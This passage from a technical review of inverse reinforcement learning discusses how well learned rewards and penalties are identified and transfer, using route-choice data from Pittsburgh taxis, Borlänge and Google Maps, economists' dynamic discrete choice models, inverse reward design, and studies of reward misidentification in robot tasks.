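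Hugessen and colleagues propose rescaling the learned penalty to solve the transfer problem. In a new task, the program can treat the learned function as a constraint and raise a new multiplier until the agent complies. In Yue and colleagues' example, multiplying the penalty of 1.1 by 1.1 lowers the unsafe path's return to 0.89, just below the safe path's 0.9. With this step, ordinary IRL can also transfer a prohibition.

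The two papers therefore disagree less than they appear to. Yue and colleagues show that the size of a learned penalty does not transfer reliably. Hugessen and colleagues use only the penalty's location, so their reply requires the learned function to have costs in the right places. A bonus of 1.1 on the safe path would explain the expert's original choice as well as a penalty on the unsafe state, but no multiplier could turn that bonus into a rule against entering the state. Restricting the function to positive costs, and keeping those costs near zero wherever the expert went, rules out the bonus. Someone must also specify that the penalty represents a prohibition and what budget to enforce.

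Yue and colleagues' guarantee is limited in two ways. With a positive budget, a learned cost can be outweighed in a new environment much as a penalty can, although they argue that it is still less sensitive to changes in the reward. Even for hard constraints, the guarantee covers only acts that would have increased the agent's reward in both environments. Forbidding an act that was useless in the original environment, like the diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's method missed, does not affect the demonstrations. If a new goal makes that move useful, neither a learned penalty nor a learned constraint will stop the agent from making it.

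## Field data on drivers and firms

Researchers who study real demonstrators can't check an estimated penalty, such as a taxi driver's dislike of left turns, against its true value, as they could in a simulation. Instead, they usually test how well the fitted model predicts trips or decisions left out of the fitting. They also fix some quantities by assumption so that the remaining weights have a unique solution, which economists call normalisation. Some normalisations are harmless, such as choosing a unit of measurement, but others are assumptions about the demonstrator that may be false.

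### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. They cut the GPS traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They fitted the model to a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403 trips. They described each route with 22 numbers: the miles driven in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the counts of five kinds of transition at intersections.

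| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips matched over at least 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds alone | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Cheapest route under weights from a Boltzmann-rational model | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The drivers clearly cared about more than speed, either the other features themselves or things correlated with them. But the last two rows, which use weights fitted under different decision rules, differ by only one percentage point in distance matched. This is weak evidence about which weights better describe what the drivers wanted.

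Ziebart and colleagues expressed the weights in seconds by assuming that drivers travel at 65 miles per hour on interstates, or about 55 seconds per mile. On this scale, each road segment adds a penalty of 1.4 seconds, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. If traffic slowed interstate driving to 70 seconds per mile, all the weights would be about 26% larger in seconds.

The features also overlap. Every transition is one of the five kinds, so adding a second to the penalty for all five and subtracting a second from the penalty for each segment changes every route's total by the same amount. The trips therefore determine how much worse a left turn is than going straight on, but not the penalty for a left turn by itself. The mileage features overlap in the same way, because each mile counts once under road type, once under speed and once under lanes.

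The feature list omits waiting time at junctions, so the turn weights include the average wait. Even the difference between the weights for turning left and going straight may therefore not measure how much drivers dislike turning left. The list also omits time of day, though Ziebart and colleagues planned to add it to explain why drivers avoid certain roads only in rush hour.

### Left turns in Borlänge

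Transport economists arrived at nearly the same model independently. In their recursive logit model, Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (*A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, 2013) treat a trip as a sequence of choices between road links. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) describes it as equivalent to Ziebart and colleagues' model, except that the economists compute the value of each link exactly by solving linear equations. As in the taxi model, the states are road links, so the reward can depend on turns.

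The model includes no discounting and no reward for arriving. Setting the arrival reward to zero loses no generality, because a bonus would cancel out, as it did on the muddy grid.

Tsukida (2020) gives the details of the study in a set of slides. The GPS data came from a road-safety project in the Swedish town of Borlänge that followed 200 vehicles for two years. Fosgerau and colleagues used the 24 vehicles that drove most often, which made 1,832 trips of at least five links. They used four features:

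- travel time on the link, in minutes
- a left turn, defined as one of between 40 and 177 degrees
- a constant for each link, which penalises routes with many crossings
- a U-turn, defined as a turn of 177 degrees or more.

In the estimates, a left turn was equivalent to about 20 seconds of driving and a crossing to about 6 seconds. On simulated trips generated with known weights, the method's estimates did not differ significantly from the true values.

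Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, fitted four models to the same trips. The "nested" models let the amount of unexplained variation differ between links, and the overlap correction adjusts for routes that share roads. Dividing each penalty by the weight on time converts it into seconds:

| Model | Weight on a minute | Weight on a left turn | Left turn | Link | U-turn | Error on held-out trips |
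|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | −2.49 | −0.93 | 22 s | 10 s | 107 s | 3.39 |
| With overlap correction | −3.06 | −1.06 | 21 s | 7 s | 89 s | 3.25 |
| Nested | −1.85 | −0.68 | 22 s | 8 s | 108 s | 3.34 |
| Nested, with overlap correction | −2.14 | −0.75 | 21 s | 6 s | 93 s | 3.20 |

The raw weight on a left turn varies by more than half between models, but its value in seconds hardly changes, as expected if the models differ mainly in how much of the behaviour they attribute to noise. The penalty is also large enough to affect route choice. In the first model, when two routes are identical except for one extra left turn, drivers take the route with the extra turn 28% of the time.

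However, the 21 seconds may reflect waiting time rather than a dislike of turning, even though the four models agree. Swedes drive on the right, so a left turn crosses oncoming traffic and often means a wait. The travel-time feature is defined for each link, and if it leaves out the wait at the junction, drivers who cared only about time would produce the same left-turn penalty. To separate a dislike of turning from waiting time, a researcher would need to measure the wait at each junction and add it as a feature. This works only if the wait varies between junctions, because if every left turn took 15 seconds, the new feature would be an exact multiple of the left-turn feature.

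A legal ban can also look like a preference. Suppose drivers are indifferent between turning left and turning right, but a quarter of junctions forbid left turns and the map does not record this. Drivers would then turn left 37.5% of the time. A model that assumes both turns are always available would infer a left-turn penalty of 0.51, equivalent to about 12 seconds under the first model's conversion between penalties and time.

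### Rare U-turns

Fosgerau and colleagues did not estimate the U-turn weight. They fixed it at −20 after finding that values around this level did not affect the other estimates. This weight effectively prohibits U-turns, since adding one makes a route about two billionths as likely as an otherwise identical route. About a third of all pairs of consecutive links in Borlänge are U-turns, so without a large penalty the model would send many drivers back and forth. At the first two models' rates, −20 converts to between six and a half and eight minutes, but this figure reflects the researchers' choice of weight rather than the drivers' choices.

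Mai and colleagues instead estimated the weight at −4.46 in the basic model, which makes a U-turn about one-ninetieth as likely. Because the estimate is finite, the sample must contain some turns that the model counts as U-turns. Yet they describe the trips as simple paths, which in the usual sense never pass the same junction twice and so cannot include ordinary U-turns. The recorded ones may be hairpin turns onto a neighbouring road or errors in matching GPS points to the map. In either case, the weight would not measure how much drivers dislike turning around.

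*Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) explicitly prohibited routes of more than 106 links in its model. On the Borlänge trips, this model did little better than the unconstrained one. The paper attributes this to uncongested roads, where the quickest routes dominate and the limit seldom matters.

### Google Maps

The largest application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2024), by Barnes and colleagues. It fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality (how closely the recommended routes match the ones people took) by 16–24%.

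Most of these parameters are weights on individual road segments. Such a weight can absorb anything that makes people use a road more or less than its other features predict, such as a slow turn at its end, a ban that the map omits or a pleasant view. Barnes and colleagues give an example from Nottingham, where the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This reward cancelled a penalty that should not have applied, rather than reflecting a preference for the gate, and it improved the recommendations.

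This is useful for recommending routes on today's roads, but misleading if someone reads the weights as preferences or applies them after the roads change. If the map's owner corrected the error in Nottingham and kept the learned weight, the model would send people out of their way to pass the gate. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns more generally that a flexible reward can absorb observation errors, unavailable alternatives and congestion.

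### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists who study firms have had to deal with this problem directly because they want to predict responses to policies. Their standard tool is dynamic discrete choice. In its usual form, this is soft-optimal IRL with unobserved payoff shocks in place of the bonus for randomising.

John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) is the classic example. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it. The state is the mileage x since the last replacement, and the rewards are

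keep: −c(x)

replace: −RC − c(0),

where c(x) is the monthly running cost and RC the cost of a replacement. As in maximum-entropy IRL, Rust chose the weights that made the recorded decisions most likely.

Two of the three things Rust had to settle beforehand do not affect predictions about when Zurcher will replace an engine on the same buses. One is the size of the unseen shocks, which sets the unit of measurement, as the temperature does. The other is the running cost of a new engine, c(0), which is set to zero because adding a constant to the running cost at every mileage raises Zurcher's costs by the same amount whatever he does.

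Rust set the discount factor to 0.9999 per month and estimated RC at about 9.8 units. When he assumed instead that Zurcher ignored the future entirely, RC fell to about 7.3, and the estimated running cost rose about 27 times as fast with mileage. A manager who ignores the future would replace an engine only if this month's savings justified it, so running costs must rise very steeply to explain the same decisions. The forward-looking version fitted significantly better, but Rust could not estimate the discount factor precisely.

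RC also combines the price of the new engine, the labour and any disruption to the service, minus the old engine's scrap value, and Zurcher's decisions reveal only the total.

### Fixing the payoff of one action

Rust assumed that running costs follow a simple curve. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar asked what the data determine without such an assumption, in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002). Their main result follows quickly from Cao and colleagues' formula,

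r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Suppose the observer knows the reward for one action a₀ in every state, and that it is zero. Then

v(s) = −λ log π(a₀|s) + γE[v(s′) | s, a₀].

This gives one equation for each unknown v(s), and the equations have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Putting v back into the formula gives the reward for every other action. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption.

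The analyst must also know the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. If the payoffs are unrestricted, any discount factor fits the data perfectly, so the better fit of Rust's forward-looking version depends on the shape he assumed for the running cost.

An anchor fixes a reward in every state, so it is a much stronger assumption than a choice of units. With 90 mileage levels, it would require 90 separate assumptions about the cost of replacing an engine. If an old engine's scrap value falls with mileage but the observer assumes it is constant, the error will distort the estimated running costs.

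### Entry costs, running costs and scrap values

The payoff from being inactive is not always zero, so inactivity is a less natural anchor than it looks. A firm that stays out of a market earns nothing from it, but a firm that has just closed may sell its equipment. Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki worked out the consequences in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (2014).

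Suppose a firm decides each year whether to be active, and the observer knows its profit from sales:

| | Active this year | Inactive this year |
|---|---|---|
| Active last year | Sales profit − running cost | Scrap value |
| Inactive last year | Sales profit − running cost − entry cost | 0 |

The entry cost, scrap value and running cost are all unknown, but the behaviour provides only two numbers, the probability that an outside firm enters and the probability that an active firm stays. If the entry cost and scrap value each rise by 1, a firm that enters pays 1 more and gets it back when it leaves, so it loses only the interest in between. Lowering the running cost by 1 − γ per year, where γ is the annual discount factor, exactly offsets that loss, so the firm behaves as before.

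The data therefore determine only two quantities, the entry cost minus the scrap value and the running cost plus (1 − γ) times the scrap value. This is the same trade-off as between step costs and goal bonuses, with the running cost as the step cost and the scrap value as the goal bonus. At γ = 0.95, lowering the running cost by 1 per year and raising both the entry cost and the scrap value by 20 fits the data equally well. The driver model avoids this problem because it has no discounting and every trip ends in the same way.

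Applied studies usually set one of the three amounts to zero. In the following example, sales profit is 1.4, γ is 0.95 and the temperature is 1. All four rows imply that 12% of outside firms enter each year and 88% of active firms stay:

| | Entry cost | Scrap value | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Scrap value set to zero | 4 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Running cost set to zero | 30 | 26 | 0 |
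| Entry cost set to zero | 0 | −4 | 1.5 |

Suppose firms pay 10 to enter and receive 6 in scrap value when they close. An observer who sets the scrap value to zero would estimate an entry cost of 4. One who instead sets the entry cost to zero would conclude that firms pay 4 to close.

Data from outside the model could determine all three amounts. If used equipment sells for 6 units, the observer can use that figure as the scrap value and calculate the other two.

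### Which policy predictions survive

The wrong row can still give the right answer for some policies. The next table shows the share of outside firms that would enter each year under three changes: a subsidy of 2 units for each entrant, a 20% cut in the entry cost, and a rise in interest rates that lowers the discount factor to 0.90.

| | Subsidy of 2 | Entry cost cut by 20% | Discount factor of 0.90 |
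|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 29% | 29% | 4% |
| Scrap value set to zero | 29% | 18% | 9% |
| Running cost set to zero | 29% | 75% | 1% |
| Entry cost set to zero | 29% | 12% | 16% |

The subsidy adds a known amount to one payoff, so rewards that were indistinguishable before it remain so afterwards, and every normalisation gives the same prediction. In all four rows, the predicted share of active firms that stay also falls from 88% to 75%, because a firm that leaves can now return more cheaply.

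The value of the 20% cut depends on the level of the entry cost, which the data do not determine. The cut is worth 2 units with the true values, but an observer who set the scrap value to zero would think it was worth 0.8. Predictions for the change in interest rates go wrong because a higher entry cost and scrap value offset a lower running cost at a rate that depends on γ, so the four sets of amounts stop being equivalent when γ changes. In the last row, predicted entry rises to 16%, when it would actually fall to 4%. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki also found, in their own numerical example, that a normalisation can reverse the sign of a predicted effect.

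Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues gave general conditions for predicting behaviour under a new policy in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021). A prediction is safe if all the rewards that fit the original behaviour lead to the same behaviour under the new policy. Known lump-sum taxes and subsidies meet this requirement. Changes that multiply part of the payoff or alter how the state evolves generally do not, unless the observer has further information. Rolland and colleagues placed the same requirement on transfer to a third environment.

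The test also applies to drivers. A toll adds a known charge, which an observer who knows the value of time can convert into seconds. But the effect of signals that halve the wait for left turns would depend on what the 21-second penalty in Borlänge represents. The penalty should fall to about 10 seconds if it is all waiting, and stay the same if it is all dislike. The recorded trips are consistent with both explanations.

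Rawat and Rust defend structural models with an example from Denmark. The country has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over time, so researchers cannot compare periods of high and low tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated a model of how Danes own and trade cars and used it to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A change in a car tax alters the price by a known amount, so it resembles the subsidy more than the 20% cut. The forecast still depends on how second-hand prices respond and on the model of how people choose. It is also hard to check, because past taxes varied so little.

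The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* recommends choosing what to learn based on the research question. By its standard, weights count as preferences only if there is a proof that the data determine them or evidence that they stay the same across settings. If travellers slow one another down, predicting the effect of a toll also requires a model of the resulting traffic. According to the review, researchers should state which actions were available, how they normalised the reward and how the data were recorded. It also grades evidence by the type of test used. Held-out trips test prediction, but testing whether a method has recovered preferences requires an actual intervention or data generated with known weights. By August 2026, the review had found only limited evidence from actual transport interventions or from transfer between road networks.

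## Tests of how the ambiguity changes the learned policy

An inferred reward can misrepresent someone's preferences and still produce a good agent. Suppose an agent optimizes the inferred reward exactly, in the environment where the demonstrations took place. If the inferred and true rewards have the same set of optimal policies there, the agent's policy is also optimal under the true reward. On the muddy grid, such an agent takes the upper route whether the mud penalty is 9 or 900.

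A policy learned from the inferred reward can be poor even if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under that reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so the program may return an agent that never reaches the goal. A mud penalty of exactly 8 causes a milder problem. Both routes then return 10, so the program may pick the muddy one, which earns only 9 under the true reward. A soft-optimal demonstrator rules out the zero reward on this grid, because that reward would make the two routes equally likely, whereas the demonstrator takes the upper one 73% of the time.

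### Imperfect optimisation

Real programs rarely find an exact optimum, so rewards with the same optimal policies can lead to different results. Dividing every reward on the muddy grid by 1,000 leaves the best route unchanged. But a program that stops searching once the possible gain falls below 0.01 could return the muddy route, which is now only 0.001 worse.

Equivalent rewards can also differ in how quickly an agent learns from them. Suppose an agent starts at the closed end of a corridor, 20 moves from the goal. It begins with every estimated value at zero, always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. If its only reward is a bonus at the goal, it learns nothing until it first reaches the goal, which takes 400 moves on average. Potential shaping can turn the bonus into a reward of zero for each move towards the goal and a negative reward for each move away.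 The agent then makes each wrong move at most once and arrives within 58 moves.

Shaping can change the final behaviour of an agent that doesn't plan ahead. Such an agent chooses every move as if it were the last one before a deadline, and on that move the three rewards in the two-state example led to different choices. For an agent with limited abilities, the best reward to train on may differ from the true one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) credits this point to Singh and colleagues (2010).

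### New maps

The earlier transfer theorems give conditions under which an inferred reward should work in a new environment. Levine, Popović and Koltun tested such transfer in experiments in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They defined a true reward on a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects, inferred a reward from demonstrations of eight moves each, and computed the best policy for the inferred reward. They measured how much less true reward that policy earned than the optimal one, both on the original map and on four new random maps.

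The true reward was positive near both an object of colour 1 and an object of colour 2, negative near colour 1 alone and zero elsewhere. A weighted sum of "near colour 1" and "near colour 2" cannot express this. If the three values are +1, −1 and 0, weights of −1 and +2 produce the first two but give a reward of 2 instead of 0 near colour 2 alone.

Levine and colleagues' method can fit nonlinear rewards and learns which features matter. With 16 or more demonstrations, it did as well as the true reward, and its rewards also worked on the new maps. Maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward improved with more demonstrations but consistently did worse. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes another remedy, a program that builds combined features such as "near colour 1 and near colour 2" from simpler ones. It also did worse in this test, which Levine and colleagues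 attribute to noise in the demonstrations.

### Lava that the designer forgot

In those tests, every feature that mattered on the new maps had also varied on the old one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead study a feature that appears only after deployment. In their example, a designer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She tests it on a map without lava, but the robot later encounters lava.

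Their method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's written reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the training map:

P(written weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ),

where φ is the list of feature totals that the robot would collect on the training map if it followed the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. One of their approximations amounts to running maximum-entropy IRL on β imaginary demonstrations with totals φ. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero whatever Alice writes. The lava weight multiplies zero and drops out, which leaves the robot exactly as uncertain about lava as before it saw her reward.

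Suppose the robot's candidate lava weights are spread evenly between −10 and +10, and crossing one lava cell would save four steps, each with a reward of −1. If the robot maximises its average return, it uses the average weight, zero, and drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the expected reward is always the same as planning for the mean of the candidate rewards, so the uncertainty has no effect. They therefore have the robot sample a set of compatible weights and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. Lava then counts as roughly −10, and the robot takes the detour.

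The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the task:

- **An unused lava indicator.** The feature list included lava, but the training map did not.
- **Two redundant sensors.** Both sensors identified the terrain correctly in training. On the test map, lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
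- **Raw readings.** No feature recorded lava. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, and Alice fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target.
- **A terrain classifier.** The robot first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target, and Alice's reward used the labels.

The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took Alice's reward literally. With two redundant sensors, the training map doesn't determine which one the reward should depend on, so the robot heads for a target on which both sensors agree. With raw readings, the candidate rewards assign different values to readings unlike any in training, so the robot avoids lava without having a concept of it. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the classifier can label lava as target before the robot accounts for its uncertainty.

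The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. Adding the same amount to a feature everywhere does not change preferences between paths of equal length, but it can change which path the rule chooses. If the designer measures features relative to one option, that option scores zero under all candidate weights, and the robot rejects it only for an alternative that is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, and the average features from the training map worked best. They suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training maps.

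A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain would also avoid a pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. Suppose lava has a penalty of 1,000, all other unfamiliar terrain is harmless, and the detour has a penalty of 4. The detour is then worthwhile only if more than 0.4% of unfamiliar terrain is lava. The training map provides no evidence about that percentage, and the worst-case rule ignores it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer.

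### Penalties inferred from one state of the world

When nobody is available to ask, the environment may contain evidence of people's preferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that starts work in a room where Alice has lived for some time. A fragile vase stands in the way and is still intact, which suggests that Alice cares about it, since she would probably have broken it by now otherwise.

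Their algorithm looks for the reward weights that make the observed state most likely. For any candidate weights, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways a soft-optimal Alice could have reached that state. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus a multiple of the reward its designer specified. Shah and colleagues compared this with following the specified reward alone, with penalising any change to the features, and with "relative reachability", which penalises actions that make other states harder to reach:

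| Task | Specified reward | Penalise changes | Relative reachability | Inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples, with no specified reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train running by using up a battery | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
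| Avoid a vase that was far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The last row covers acts that a demonstrator had no reason to try. Suppose Alice would break the vase on half of her trips if she didn't care about it. The vase is then up to 1,024 times as likely to survive ten trips if she does care. But if her route never passes the vase, it is equally likely to survive whether or not she cares. In that case, the robot inferred a weight near zero and broke the vase. When Shah and colleagues told the robot only that Alice could have started anywhere, it avoided the vase, because some of her possible routes passed it.

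The method assumes that the robot knows how the environment works, which it needs to distinguish the effects of Alice's actions from what would have happened anyway. Someone must also supply the features and an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. Performance worsened when the assumed time was too short. When it was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid but undervalued the apples, because picking only two in 100 steps suggests that Alice doesn't want them much.

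Some of the inferred weights were wrong even where the robot succeeded. The robot gave carpets a small positive reward because Alice's likely routes crossed them. In the battery task, it inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The observed state can hardly separate these two preferences, and either one leads the robot to put a battery in the train. In a house without a train, the dislike of batteries might lead it to throw them away.

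*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-coded features and known dynamics with learned models. In simulated robots, the algorithm reproduced a specific skill from a single state of an agent performing it. This tested imitation, so it does not show whether the method finds side-effect penalties in complex environments.

### Choosing one reward from the compatible set

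Instead of planning with many compatible rewards, a program can pick one and train on it. Researchers have proposed several rules for this, along with rules that choose a policy or a prediction directly:

| Rule | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | The demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by as much as the limits on the reward allow | An exactly optimal demonstrator |
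| Bayesian average | The highest return on average over the compatible rewards | A correct prior and decision rule |
| Least squares | With enough data, one particular compatible reward | A soft-optimal demonstrator, with a known discount factor and temperature |
| Worst case | The smallest possible maximum loss | The true reward is in the compatible set |
| Coupled minimax | With enough data, the best policy in the new environment for a reward normalised in advance | A soft-optimal demonstrator, a correct normalisation and data that cover the relevant states |

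The largest-margin rule tends to set penalties at whatever limit the observer chose. In the two-state example, suppose an exactly optimal agent always stays dry and the observer allows state rewards between −10 and 10. The widest margin comes from +10 for the dry state and −10 for mud, and raising the limit to 100 makes the inferred penalty ten times as large. Levine and colleagues found that several margin-based methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, consistently did worse than maximum-entropy IRL. The demonstrations were noisy, which violates the assumption behind the margin.

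In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action. This makes the choice unique despite potential shaping. They prove that an estimate from a long enough record comes close to this reward if the demonstrator's policy meets certain conditions, such as giving every action at least a minimum probability. They note that the rule picks a representative and does not remove the ambiguity. The work is theoretical, so it gives no evidence about how well the chosen reward transfers.

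The two-state example gives some idea. The least-squares rule splits the penalty almost evenly, with a charge of 0.90 for starting a move in mud and 0.99 for choosing mud as the next state, plus a constant that does not affect behaviour. The charge for choosing mud depends only on the agent's choice, so a failed attempt to leave does not incur it. The following table shows how often an agent in the dry state chooses mud under each reward, first in the original environment and then in sticky mud, where half of all attempts to leave fail:

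| Reward | Original | Sticky mud |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 1.8 for choosing mud | 14% | 14% |
| Least-squares choice | 14% | 9% |
| Charge of 2 for starting a move in mud | 14% | 5% |

The least-squares reward is a compromise between the two simple explanations. If either is true, the reward is wrong in sticky mud, but less wrong than the other explanation would be. A Bayesian observer who starts with independent normal priors of equal width, centred on zero, for the two penalties has a posterior mean equal to this reward. The least-squares rule therefore amounts to a particular prior here, and an observer with reason to expect one of the penalties should use a different prior.

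Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the task rather than the reward. For each possible answer, which can be a policy, a prediction or a reward, they find the compatible reward under which that answer would cause the largest loss. They then choose the answer for which this loss is smallest. When the answer is a reward, the best choice may fall between compatible rewards without being compatible itself.

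In an example of the rule, an agent values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and the program has to estimate how much the agent prefers always steering right to always steering left on a short road. The true difference in return is 0.39. From one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, the program found that the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. It reported the midpoint, 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82. A program that used an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

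The range includes zero, so the feedback did not determine which policy the agent preferred. This warning is at least as useful as the estimate, because a single inferred reward would have hidden it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that their algorithm comes close to the lowest possible worst-case error with a moderate amount of data, but only for comparing two policies. Their small example used exact policies and transition probabilities. The guarantee also fails if the feedback is misleading and the true reward lies outside the set.

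Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study estimation error after the analyst has settled the ambiguity by assumption. The analyst fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy, as when economists set the payoff of one action to zero. The usual procedure then infers the reward in the old environment and plans with it in the new one, so any error in the first step carries into the second. Their coupled method solves the equations for both environments together. To a first approximation, this cancels the effect of solving the first set of equations imperfectly, but it does not cancel errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

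Hao and colleagues tested both procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. The new environment had different dynamics, discounting and temperature. With 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one, the results were:

| Temperature in the new environment | Squared value error, two steps | Squared value error, coupled | Reward lost, two steps | Reward lost, coupled |
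|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The coupled method reduced the squared error in state values by about 90%, but it reduced the reward lost by only 1–4%. An error that raises the value of every action in a state equally does not change which action the agent prefers. A larger error in the inferred reward did not always produce a worse policy either. At the lowest temperature, a variant of the coupled method had a squared error of 18.6 in the inferred reward, against 5.6 for the two-step procedure, yet its policy lost slightly less reward.

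The bound on the lost reward shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many observations. Both procedures approach the same answer as the data grow. If the normalisation is false, for example because giving no treatment carries a penalty that the analyst set to zero, both approach the wrong policy.

### Correlated and missing features

All five rules assume that the set of candidate rewards contains the true one, or something close to it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what happens when a learner relies on the wrong features. They trained neural networks on comparisons between pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrations, but the comparisons followed the same exponential formula as soft-optimal choices. The trajectories came from an expert program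 with varying amounts of random error. Each network saw 52,326 comparisons, and a simulated robot then trained on the reward it had learned:

| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well but still produced poor policies. The bad policies scored higher than the good ones under the learned reward, so the problem was not simply that training had failed to find a good policy for it. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Speed was slightly positively correlated with reward in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far outside the range of that data. When Tien and colleagues removed speed and other irrelevant features,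 performance improved greatly.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a similar example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. These agents received the true reward during training, so a correct reward does not protect against correlated features either.

Missing features reduced performance just as much. In one version of the feeding task, the reward network had no information about the food. A robot trained on the learned reward brought the spoon close to the mouth without keeping food on it, and success fell to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward, with the same information missing, succeeded 99% of the time. The missing information was therefore needed to infer the reward but not to do the task.

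More data did not reliably help. With noisy comparisons, some networks with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than networks with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. In the scratching task, neither more data nor larger networks worked, but adding a feature for "has scratched" improved performance sharply. The same mechanism applies to a short list of hand-designed features, but the failure rates do not, because these were neural networks with many inputs.

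### Uncertain weights and a wrong feature list

The feeding task shows the difference between not knowing the weights and having the wrong features. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position (positive in front, negative behind) are equal. The network penalised the signed difference, so it gave a higher reward to a spoon behind the patient's head than to one at the mouth.

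Suppose all the trajectories keep the spoon in front of the head, and the true penalty is 1 per unit of distance. If the feature list contains both the distance and the signed difference, any split of the penalty between them fits the data. For a spoon 0.3 units behind the head, the compatible rewards then range from −0.3 to +0.3, provided neither weight can be a bonus. A Bayesian observer sees this disagreement, and a worst-case planner keeps the spoon in front. If the list contains only the signed difference, a single weight fits perfectly. As more data from the front accumulate, the observer becomes certain of that weight, but its reward for the spoon behind the head is still wrong by 0.6.

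In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) make this distinction for robots that learn from people. They argue that a Bayesian robot infers which of its candidate rewards is right without checking whether any of them is. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. A standard method would attribute the push to some feature the robot does have.

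The robot estimates the person's consistency (the inverse of the temperature) along with the weights. If the person's behavior seems close to random under every set of weights, the robot infers that it probably lacks a feature and learns less from the push. This method was tested with demonstrations and physical corrections on a robot arm with seven joints, and the reported results are promising for tasks with few features.

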